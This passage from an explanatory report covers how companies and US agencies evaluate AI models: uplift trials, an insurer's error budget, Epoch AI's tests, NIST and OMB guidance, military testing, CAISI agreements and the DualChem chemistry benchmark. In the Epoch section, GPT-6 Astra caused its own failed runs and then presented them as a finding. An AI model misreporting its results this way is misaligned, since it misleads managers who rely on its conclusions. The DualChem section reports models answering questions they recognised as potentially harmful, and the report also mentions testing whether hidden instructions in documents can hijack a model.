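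In August 2025 METR started a larger trial with newer tools. For developers who had taken part before, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits the estimate is a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Unlike the earlier trial, which found a slowdown, both estimates are speedups, but both intervals include no effect.

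The true speed-up may be larger. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Some participants also kept tasks out of the trial. If a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time on half of them but makes no difference to the rest, the real saving is 25%. But if the developer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

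METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers only one task and can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, but it does provide the comparison a buyer needs when a vendor offers an upgrade.

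Surveys are quicker than trials but less reliable. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI sped up their work by a median of three times and increased its value by 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how far such estimates had been from measured results.

Averaging all the trials would be the wrong way to settle these conflicts. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of developers' productivity, 10 of them randomised, but they differ widely in design. Six tested GitHub Copilot, and the rest used other tools. An average across them would combine different products, tasks and years, so it would not describe any product a company could buy.

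Faster work on one task may also bring no benefit to the customer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms and compared firms that had adopted AI coding tools with firms that had not yet done so. Coding became more productive, but software output did not rise to match. When firms used AI agents, reviewers took longer and sent back a larger share of the changes for revision. Firms chose when to adopt, so other changes at the same time could explain part of these results. Still, the insurer should count claims settled as well as minutes per file, in case faster handlers only lengthen the queue for senior approval.

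### Twenty-eight deployment cases

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic. They point to 28 cases from education, health care, software and law, and describe three ways in which a good score can mislead:

- **The score measures the wrong thing.** About 40% of a coding assistant's completions contained a known type of security weakness, which tests of whether the code works don't reveal.
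- **The benefit doesn't last.** Students may complete more assignments with AI without being able to do the work alone later.
- **The average hides a group.** An algorithm that used cost to predict which patients needed extra care under-enrolled Black patients.

Mondal and Bhardwaj don't explain how they found their cases, but the caption of their table describes every system in it as one that scored well and failed in use. They evidently chose the cases for this gap between scores and performance in use. The cases show that the gap can occur and what forms it takes, but not how often it occurs, because this selection would have excluded any system that scored well and worked well.

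The paper's count of cases also varies from 24 to 28. Several of the systems are not generative AI, including COMPAS, which predicts reoffending, and a hospital model that missed 67% of sepsis cases. One entry is a plausible harm to learning from AI summaries, inferred from research on memory rather than observed in a deployment.

Mondal and Bhardwaj's paper is more useful as advice on what to measure. They recommend testing people again without the model after those people have used it for some time. If claims handlers lose the habit of reading files closely, an insurer that measures only their work with the model won't notice until the model is unavailable.

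### When the model changes before the trial ends

By the time a careful trial is published, customers may no longer be buying the product it tested. The medical trial finished collecting data in October 2024 and was published 16 months later, in February 2026. Trials also cost far more than benchmarks, because people have to do the work and someone has to check it.

Raman and colleagues propose staged evaluation, which reserves trials for the questions that nothing cheaper can answer. For the insurer it would work like this:

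1. Compare the conditions of the benchmark with those of the job. The benchmark may use typed documents, for example, while a fifth of claims files are handwritten.
2. Collect a sample of real files and requests.
3. Test the model on them, and improve the system if its performance falls too far.
4. List the assumptions about what handlers do with the summaries, and rank them by how much damage a false one would do and how little existing research says about it.
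5. Run a trial of the most important ones, such as whether handlers still open the file when a summary looks complete.

Raman's group reply to concerns about cost that the early stages need only a few samples and that each confirmed assumption makes later tests simpler. Small samples are enough to detect large effects. For example, an evaluator could detect a fall from 95% to 83% with about 100 cases under each condition. But the insurer would need about 2,300 cases under each condition to detect a rise in omitted injuries from 1% to 2%, so early stages with small samples can find only obvious problems.

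Staged evaluation addresses the complaint that trials are expensive better than the complaint that they are slow. It can rule out a bad system before anyone pays for a trial, but the last stage takes as long as before. Some findings about people, such as how often handlers open files, may still hold after the model is replaced, though even those can change. The proposal is also untested, since its designers have only applied it to a trial that had already finished.

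Speed is less of a problem for a business with a steady flow of similar work. The insurer can measure time saved within days, and it could repeat METR's newer design at every upgrade by randomly assigning some files to the old version and some to the new. Smaller organisations could share the expense. Schwartz and Waters propose large panels of remote participants who would try commercial systems on realistic tasks, so that companies wouldn't each have to build their own tests or reveal private data. The insurer would still have to check that its own handlers respond in the same way as participants recruited online.

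### Military uplift studies

CSIS wants defence organisations to make uplift studies routine. It suggests running them in controlled wargames and simulated theatres of war, and measuring teams' speed, accuracy and judgement of when to trust the system. Such studies are a better basis for deciding what to buy than a public benchmark score, but wargames are a weak way to conduct them.

A wargame can occupy a room full of officers for a day or more and produce one result. The decisions within it can't be counted as independent results, because each depends on the ones before. Suppose teams with AI win 7 games out of 10 and teams without it win 5 out of 10. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 42 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 50% to 70%, the organisers would need about 90 games in each group. At one game per working day, all 180 games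 would take more than eight months. Having the same officers play a scenario both with and without AI would not give a fair comparison, because they would know what was coming the second time.

Wargame results are artificial too. Nobody dies, the opponents are usually colleagues, and an umpire uses rules to decide whether a plan works. If a plan succeeds because it suits the rules, the AI gets credit for a plan that may fail against a real enemy. Organisers could run thousands of games with language models as the players, but that would measure how models, rather than officers, respond to AI advice.

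Narrower tasks provide far more evidence. The intelligence agency could give 40 analysts 25 sets of old reports each, include the model's summaries with a random half of the sets, and count how many known warnings the analysts notice. That would produce 1,000 observations in a few days, but analysts who know they are in a trial may read more carefully than they would at the end of an ordinary shift.

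## How companies evaluate the models they use

Trials with real users are expensive, so a careful firm saves them for the best candidates. It starts by writing down the task and how serious each kind of error would be. Then it collects real cases, has its own experts label them, and compares candidate systems on them. The firm pilots the winner, deploys it in stages, and keeps checking it afterwards.

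OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025), a guide for managers, describes three steps: specify, measure and improve. First, a small team of technical staff and people who know the job writes down the system's purpose and every important decision in the workflow. The team pairs dozens of typical inputs with the outputs it wants, and reviews 50 to 100 outputs from an early version to sort the errors into types. Next, it tests the system in conditions close to real use, including rare but high-stakes cases. A model can do some of the grading if experts regularly audit it. To improve the system after launch, the company samples its logs, sends ambiguous or high-stakes cases to experts, and adds their judgements to the test.

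Reviewing 50 to 100 outputs is a good way to find common faults. A fault that affects 5% of summaries has a 92% chance of appearing at least once in 50. But a fault that affects 0.5% has only a 39% chance of appearing in 100, and at the insurer's volume it would spoil 250 files a year. OpenAI doesn't explain how many cases a company needs before it can decide to launch. Its three steps also don't include comparing rival vendors or deciding whether to abandon the project, and the guide ends by directing readers to the documentation for OpenAI's own products. The buyer has to add these steps, because a company that sells models has little reason to include them.

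### A plan for the insurer

The insurer first needs to estimate the cost of errors. OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design*, a programming tutorial about checking expense receipts, does this so that developers don't spend time on improvements worth very little.

Suppose the claims assistant saves handlers six minutes a file. Over 50,000 files that is 5,000 hours, or $300,000 at $60 an hour, and the model costs $20,000 a year to run. Of the remaining $280,000, the insurer decides that errors may use up at most $160,000. It divides this error budget as follows:

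| Error | Average cost | Highest acceptable rate | Files a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted injury | $200 | 1% | 500 | $100,000 |
| Wrong amount or date | $50 | 2% | 1,000 | $50,000 |
| Summary too poor to use | $4 | 5% | 2,500 | $10,000 |

The $200 average is based on the assumption that handlers catch nine in ten omissions when they open the file, at almost no cost, and that each one they miss leads to a wrong payment costing $2,000. If handlers come to trust the summaries and catch only half, the average rises to $1,000. The same 1% omission rate would then cost $500,000 a year, more than the assistant saves.

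Next, the insurer draws two separate random samples from last year's closed claims, one of 200 files and one of 630, and senior handlers list the injuries in each file. The insurer compares four shortlisted systems on the 200 files, then runs only the winner on the 630. It tests the winner on fresh files because the best of four scores is usually partly due to luck.

OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* distinguishes industry benchmarks, standard numerical scores such as ROUGE, and tests that a company writes for its own application. ROUGE measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A summary that leaves out only the words "fractured wrist" can still get a high score, so the insurer should count omitted injuries directly.

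The assistant passes if it omits an injury in no more than two of the 630 files. If its true omission rate is 1%, it has a 5% chance of passing, and if the true rate is 0.2%, it has an 87% chance. An assistant with a true rate of 0.5% is well within the allowed rate but would pass 39% of the time. Doubling the sample and allowing six omissions would raise that assistant's chance of passing to about 56%. At five minutes a file, the original sample takes about 53 hours to check, and the larger one takes twice as long.

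The insurer can reject the assistant at the third omission without checking the remaining files, because they couldn't change the result. An assistant that omits injuries in 3% of files would reach its third omission after about 100 files on average. But the insurer shouldn't accept an assistant early, even if the results look good. If it also accepted any assistant that had no omissions in the first 300 files, the chance of accepting one with a true omission rate of 1% would rise from 5% to 8%.

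The insurer pilots an assistant that passes, comparing handlers' work with and without it and recording how often they open the full file. If the pilot confirms the savings, the insurer uses the assistant for a tenth of incoming files and has a second handler check the first 400 summaries, which takes about a month. The insurer halts the release at the fourth omission. If 2% of summaries have omissions, the chance of a halt is about 96%, and if 0.2% do, it is about 1%. Once the assistant handles every file, the insurer estimates the cost of errors from a regular sample and goes back to the previous step if that cost exceeds $40,000 in a quarter.

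American insurers may also have to show this work to their regulators. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of US state insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI that each state can choose to issue. States that issue it expect insurers to keep a written programme for the AI systems they use in decisions about customers, test those systems, and check any they buy from vendors. The bulletin sets no maximum error rate, so each insurer has to choose and defend its own.

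### What companies say they do

Published accounts of in-house testing mostly come from companies with results they want to share. OpenAI says its teams have created dozens of tests for particular products and internal workflows. Every (2026), a company that publishes writing about AI, is building a personal benchmark for each employee from the corrections they already give to AI. Its head of evaluations concluded from his own benchmark that a smaller model could do much of his daily work. This is useful to a company that pays for every request, but the benchmark reflects only one person's standards.

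The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* reports another approach, in which ordinary programs check the records an agent leaves when it acts inside business software. If the insurer's agent settles a claim, for example, a few lines of code can confirm that the payment is below the policy limit. These checks cost little to run and give the same result every time, but they can't show whether the amount was fair.

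None of these accounts shows how many companies test on their own data, who usually does the grading or how often companies retest. Companies that publish their methods are probably also more careful than those that don't, so the accounts are useful for ideas but a poor guide to normal practice.

### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

Epoch AI has gone further than most companies by testing whether models can do its employees' work. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* explains that he didn't rely on GDPval, a benchmark of office tasks, because models matched human experts on it soon after its release, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar benchmarks in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* and found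 that their tasks were well defined and fairly self-contained. A model could therefore score highly without being able to do a whole job.

In October Epoch AI published a larger test (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks from five areas of Epoch's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, its own Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

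In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI graded models' work by the standards it applies to its staff, so that a score of 100% would mean a model could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. They add that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying, and a manager who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

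In November, Hong tested the two newer models and four others on real Epoch tasks (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Again, none met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on Epoch's index of general capability (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

The October test has only 11 tasks, so a model that fails all of them might still be able to complete up to 24% of similar ones. If scores typically vary by 20 points from task to task, the 65% average has a margin of error of about 13 points. The choice of tasks also affects the result. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once a model can do it, models will keep failing the remaining tasks even as they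 take over more work.

The standard is also strict. Many employees' first drafts need revision too, so a company that copies the method should grade some human drafts on the same rubric. The test also measures whether a model can work alone, whereas the insurer's handlers check the assistant's work. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements might save a handler time or waste it, depending on how long the other 35% takes to find and fix. Even so, other firms can easily adopt Epoch's method by taking tasks that staff do regularly, giving the model what a new employee would get, and repeating the test when a better model comes out.

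### What gets in the way

Tests like these need experts, who usually have other work to do. Esposito and Zhang use pay data from the platform micro1 on more than a thousand credentialed professionals to document a premium for people who can make hard judgements. The insurer has an easier task than a benchmark designer because it needs ordinary files rather than exceptionally hard questions, and it already employs experienced handlers. However, those handlers can't settle claims while they are labelling the 630 files.

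The same difference limits where some advice on test design applies. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) recommends tasks of real business value, written or specified by experts, and results that show where a system fails as well as its average score, all of which suits the insurer. Steunebrink also recommends tasks near the limit of what the best models can do. Those tasks are right for ranking models, but they would make the assistant's error rate look far worse than it will be on normal files.

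Steunebrink also advises using control submissions. The insurer could test its human checkers the same way as a model judge, by giving them summaries from which it has deleted an injury. If the checkers miss a fifth of these deletions, an assistant that appears to omit injuries in 1% of files probably does so in about 1.25%.

If privacy rules or contracts require the insurer to keep medical notes in-house, it can test only models with published weights, and in Epoch's October test such models struggled even with well-defined tasks. The insurer may have to choose between the best model and the one it can test freely. Relying on a vendor's testing tools is also risky, because the vendor can withdraw them. OpenAI announced that its Evals platform would become read-only on 31 October 2026 and shut down on 30 November. A company should keep its test files and its experts' grades somewhere it controls.

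Vendors' figures can rarely replace a company's own tests. Schwartz and Waters give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", from which a reader can't tell what the 11% is a share of or under what conditions it was measured. If 11% of summaries contain an invented statement, an insurer that generates 50,000 summaries a year would get 5,500 bad ones. If 11% of sentences do, a ten-sentence summary would have a 69% chance of containing at least one invented statement, assuming the errors are independent.

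Managers are also under pressure to move quickly, and vendors add to it. The first of the seven lessons for companies in OpenAI's *AI in the Enterprise* is "Start with evals", and the third is "Start now and invest early". The two are compatible if the tests are ready before the purchase. But new models arrive quickly. Epoch published its results for Fable 5.1 in late October, and by 11 November Fable 5.2 had overtaken it on the general index. A company that needs three months to test a model will always be choosing among old ones. However, the insurer can reuse most of its preparation, because the labelled files can also be used to test new models. It would need fresh files only for the final acceptance test, once its staff had tuned the system on the old ones.

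Companies also have a reason to keep their results private. OpenAI tells managers that a large set of their own graded examples is a valuable asset that competitors will find hard to copy. This is probably true, so ten insurers may each pay to discover that the same model misreads handwritten notes. Schwartz and Waters observe that even when organisations publish local studies, they rarely collect their findings in a common format, so readers can't compare one site with another. Insurers could share a list of error types and their frequency without revealing any claims files, but each would be helping its rivals.

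### In-house tests or outside evaluators

Some people in the industry see private testing as a strength. Wang (2026), in *Why serious AI builders are skipping third-party evals*, calls in-house evaluation a new way for companies to stand out from competitors. The best argument for it is that only the company knows what it counts as good work. An outside evaluator doesn't know, for example, that a particular insurer pays more for a missed injury than for a wrong date, and may not be allowed to see the insurer's files. In-house staff can also rerun a test on the day a vendor changes the model.

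The argument for outside evaluation starts with the incentives of whoever runs the test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* criticises AI companies for using different methods, so that readers can't compare their published scores, and for running internal tests that nobody else can see. It proposes giving evaluation to third-party auditors, and claims that every other high-stakes industry has done so. That overstates how independent auditors are, since companies usually choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that outside evaluation involves more people with a wider range of expertise, including lawyers and doctors. The speaker regards internal and outside testing as complementary.

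Differences in whose product is being tested explain much of the disagreement. An AI company that grades its own model gains from a high score. An insurer that tests a model before buying it has good reason to look for faults, because it loses money if the score is too generous. After the purchase, the managers who chose the model have to report whether it works, which gives them a reason to judge it favorably.

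The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency addressed a similar problem in their 2011 guidance on banks' statistical models. They said that the people who validate a model should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it, and no stake in the outcome. The insurer could follow this guidance by having its internal auditors draw the 630 files and apply the stopping rule. Its data and its knowledge of the job would stay in-house, and the team that wants the assistant wouldn't decide whether it passes.

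Outside evaluators are most useful for questions whose answers are the same for every customer, such as whether hidden instructions in a document can take control of the model. Specialists can test this more thoroughly than an insurer could, and hundreds of buyers can share the cost. But outside evaluators can't tell the insurer how many injuries its own assistant will miss.

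## How governments evaluate models

US federal agencies buy many of the same models as companies, but unlike most companies, they are under written orders to test them. The government also publishes testing guidance for everyone else, uses models in its armed forces and intelligence services, and examines new models for dangerous abilities. Different offices do these jobs, and some publish much more than others.

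### Guidance for civil agencies

In January 2026 NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments until the end of March. The guide is voluntary. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or audit AI systems, but also hopes to inform purchasing decisions. The guide has three parts, which follow the order of an evaluation. A benefits office that wants a model to summarise disability claims might use them like this:

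1. Define the objectives and select benchmarks. The office decides whether it is comparing models or checking one against a minimum standard, and looks for a test whose files resemble its own.
2. Implement and run the evaluation. The office fixes the instructions, tools and length limits, runs the test and looks for faults in the records.
3. Analyse and report the results. The office gives the score with a margin of error, for which NIST AI 800-3 supplies the statistics, and names the exact version it tested.

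The second step can go wrong without anyone noticing. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, divides this step into designing the protocol, experimenting with elicitation, writing the code, running the test and debugging it. Debugging matters because a fault in the software can look like a weakness in the model. For example, if the benefits office's program silently cuts off every file after 20 pages, the summaries will omit any diagnosis on page 21. The document came out in July and still links to NIST's January draft, so NIST had probably not published a final version by then.

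A benchmark can't show whether claimants get correct decisions sooner. For wider questions like this, NIST published a second draft in August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. According to a commentary in the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, the organisation first states its objectives and organises the evaluation around them, then defines and builds the measurements, and finally carries them out and interprets the evidence.

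The finished assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the benefits office, an Event might be a day when caseworkers decide old claims with the assistant's help. A Tool might be software that records whether they open the full file, and a Block might hold the data on wrong decisions.

The commentary describes organisations that have become very good at proving that they completed an assessment without proving that they assessed the right risk. A method that starts with objectives makes that mistake harder to make, but agencies that choose different objectives can't compare their results, and an agency under pressure could choose objectives that its system easily meets.

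### What US law already requires

Neither guide is binding, but *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that existing law already gives federal agencies the authority and the duty to keep evaluating the AI they use. The paper begins with a law school that nearly licensed a new AI product under terms that banned any "test or review" of it. The school got the ban removed at the last minute. In a federal contract for a system that affects people's rights, the same ban would conflict with the government's purchasing rules.

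Those rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. Two OMB memos from April 2025 cover the use and purchase of AI. Their strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it under realistic conditions, write an assessment of its purpose, benefits and risks, and have an independent reviewer within the agency check that assessment. The agency must also monitor the system once it is in use. The purchasing memo calls for contracts with measurable outcomes and for government staff who actively check them.

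Whether the benefits office's assistant counts as high-impact depends on how caseworkers use its summaries. A summary is plainly a principal basis for the decision if caseworkers decide claims from it alone, but the office could argue that it isn't if they read the whole file. Over time, caseworkers may stop reading the whole file without anyone reclassifying the system.

The Biden administration's 2024 memos contained much the same requirements, and the Trump administration replaced those memos but kept most of their structure. A president can withdraw a memo at any time, so Ho and colleagues also look to older laws. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and report on progress, the Evidence Act of 2018 requires larger agencies to plan formal evaluations, and procurement law lets the government inspect what it buys.

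These laws allow agencies to test models more clearly than they require it. None was written for language models, and an agency could report how fast it decides claims without testing the assistant that summarises them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge practical obstacles, mainly a lack of independence and resources. Agencies reported about 1,700 uses of AI in 2024, more than twice as many as in 2023, and classified over 10% of them as affecting rights or safety. At least 170 systems therefore need test files, expert graders and regular checks. A reviewer inside the agency may be independent of the team that bought a system, but is not independent of the agency's head, who may have publicly announced the system.

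The OMB memo on AI use also excludes AI that is part of a national security system, so it would not cover the intelligence agency's assistant.

### Military users

The armed forces have tested equipment under formal rules for decades, which they call "test and evaluation". In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. In operational testing, typical military users try it under realistic combat conditions. Testers then judge whether the system is effective, meaning that users can accomplish their mission with it, and suitable, meaning that they can learn, maintain and depend on it. US law requires major weapons programmes to complete operational testing before full production. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees that testing and reports to Congress.

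A developmental test of the intelligence agency's assistant would count the warnings missing from its summaries. An operational test would have ordinary analysts use the assistant on a night shift with a backlog, and count the warnings they failed to act on. Operational testing is close to an uplift trial, but it doesn't always include a group working without the new system.

Language models fit these rules badly. Software that an agency licenses from a vendor rarely counts as a major weapons programme, so the legal requirement often doesn't apply. An aircraft also keeps roughly the same design for years, while a vendor may replace a model several times a year. The operational test office has fewer people to handle these problems since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut in May 2025 to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size.

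The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has published guidelines for testing AI models and has run some tests itself. In January 2025 it announced the results of a trial in military medicine, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts looked for faults in three language models. One of the two tasks was summarising clinical notes. The participants reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. The trial is useful for finding types of error, but the count doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would meet one, because people looking for faults don't choose typical requests.

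According to CSIS, the guidelines lack an active repository of benchmarks based on military work. CSIS wants tests of whether a model follows the law of armed conflict, functions with degraded communications and detects deception. Its own benchmark of foreign-policy decisions presents models with international crises and records whether their responses tend towards escalation or cooperation. The benchmark doesn't measure whether escalation was the wrong choice in a particular crisis, which a planner would still need to know.

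A shared repository of tests would save each command from building the same test, and rival teams could correct each other's work. But if the repository were public, its tests could end up in models' training data, and foreign governments could learn what the Pentagon worries about. If it were classified, outside researchers couldn't check it for mistakes.

CSIS also suggests judging models as commanders judge junior staff officers, by how well they interpret the commander's intent and handle ambiguity. Those are better criteria than a quiz score. But a commander learns to trust an officer by observing the same person over months. After a model update, evaluators would have to repeat some of their observations.

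Meanwhile, agencies face pressure to adopt AI faster. In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum calling for deeper partnerships with AI companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the memorandum tells agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff and to ensure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement can't stop an unsuitable system until an agency turns each of those words into a test with a pass mark.

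### Analytic standards for intelligence

For the intelligence agency's assistant, part of a yardstick already exists. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2015, sets standards that US analysts' written work must meet. Several of them convert easily into checks on a summary:

| Standard for analysts | Possible check on the assistant |
|---|---|
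| Describe the quality and credibility of sources | The summary keeps a warning that a source has been wrong before |
| Express uncertainty properly | A "likely" event in the report is still "likely" in the summary |
| Separate information from judgement | The summary doesn't present an analyst's assumption as a reported fact |
| Consider alternatives | The summary mentions a second explanation that the report takes seriously |
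| Explain changes in judgement | The summary says when a report reverses an earlier assessment |

The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. If an assistant changes "likely" to "very likely" in a summary, it raises the lowest probability a reader would consider from 55% to 80%. If this happened in 2% of summaries, it would affect 1,000 reports a year. Software can find most such changes by comparing the probability words in each report and its summary, and an analyst can then check the cases it flags.

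The directive doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable, because it was written to improve analysts' work, not to accept or reject a product. The agency would have to set a limit for each kind of error, as the insurer does with its error budget. It should probably set the strictest limit for lost warnings about sources, since a reader of the summary can't tell that one is missing.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

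Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities need access to them before release. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* notes that these build on August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI has renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

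According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations when the agreements were announced, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where a weapons expert can compare a model's answer with secret knowledge. This would be impossible if the questions had to be sent to a company's servers. Experts from across the government take part through a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), formed in November 2024.

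The announcement says that the agreements encourage voluntary improvements to products, but it doesn't say how many of the 40 evaluations led to improvements. The number of evaluations alone doesn't show whether developers fixed serious problems as a result.

CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The story puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the centre hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and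 money, while critics fear it could let politics influence the findings.

### The June order and the August framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gives several departments 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that its section on these measures does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

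The order provides for at most 30 days, or about 21 working days, while the EU's code of practice treats 20 working days as a minimum. An earlier draft of the order called for 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) points out that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order's benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a chemical weapon might never meet the definition. The government has other means of pressure. According to CRS, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

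A week after the order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, the pause was due to growing fears that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to continue its evaluations and share the results within the government. The White House said publicly only that many agencies contribute to its AI policy.

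A White House official said that the voluntary framework was ready by its August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). But CAISI's reports remained paused, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST continued other evaluation work, launching its AI Technology Evaluation in July and releasing the TEVV-Athlon draft in August.

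The framework is also secret. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not released it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement it had made in September.

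The order requires only some of this secrecy. It calls for a classified benchmarking process, but it describes the framework for working with developers as voluntary, not classified. The government could therefore publish how a company applies, who decides and how long each stage takes without revealing the tests.

### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. This is a practical concern because small choices in a test can reverse its result, as a five-hour limit would have done for GPT-6.2 Astra on UK AISI's network. When a finding that a model is "below the threshold" is classified, readers cannot tell which kind of test produced it.

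The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as independent assessors. These centres already do secure work for the government, and their operating agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order doesn't define what qualifies a company for early access to the most powerful models.

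The proposal would make the assessors more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which also provides much of these centres' funding. An assessor would probably still catch technical errors, but might hesitate to say publicly that the NSA had set the wrong threshold. The federation accepts that adding another assessor would take time and resources, and any extra time would have to fit within the 30-day window.

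### A chemistry test

One result of CAISSI's work did become public in October. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre. Experts wrote questions with both harmless and harmful uses, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, because existing tests concentrated on openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered around 50% of the questions correctly. The best model answered about 67% correctly.

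With 600 questions, the margin of error on 67% is about 4 points, so the best models are clearly ahead of the typical one. Models often recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose and answered it anyway. Contrary to Scale's expectations, they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

A Scale researcher said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. The accuracy scores don't measure that. A model may answer a question correctly even if a novice could have found the answer in a textbook, or would fail at the next step in the laboratory. Unlike a set of questions, a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, which Ho and colleagues cite, had a comparison group. It found that plans for biological attacks made with language models were no more viable than plans made with the internet alone. Those models are now very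 old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them. It sells testing services to governments and companies and describes DualChem as a possible blueprint for more such work, so it has an interest in the test's reputation. The government chose the subject, and Scale says the government should interpret the results and make any policy decisions.

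### Secrecy and publication

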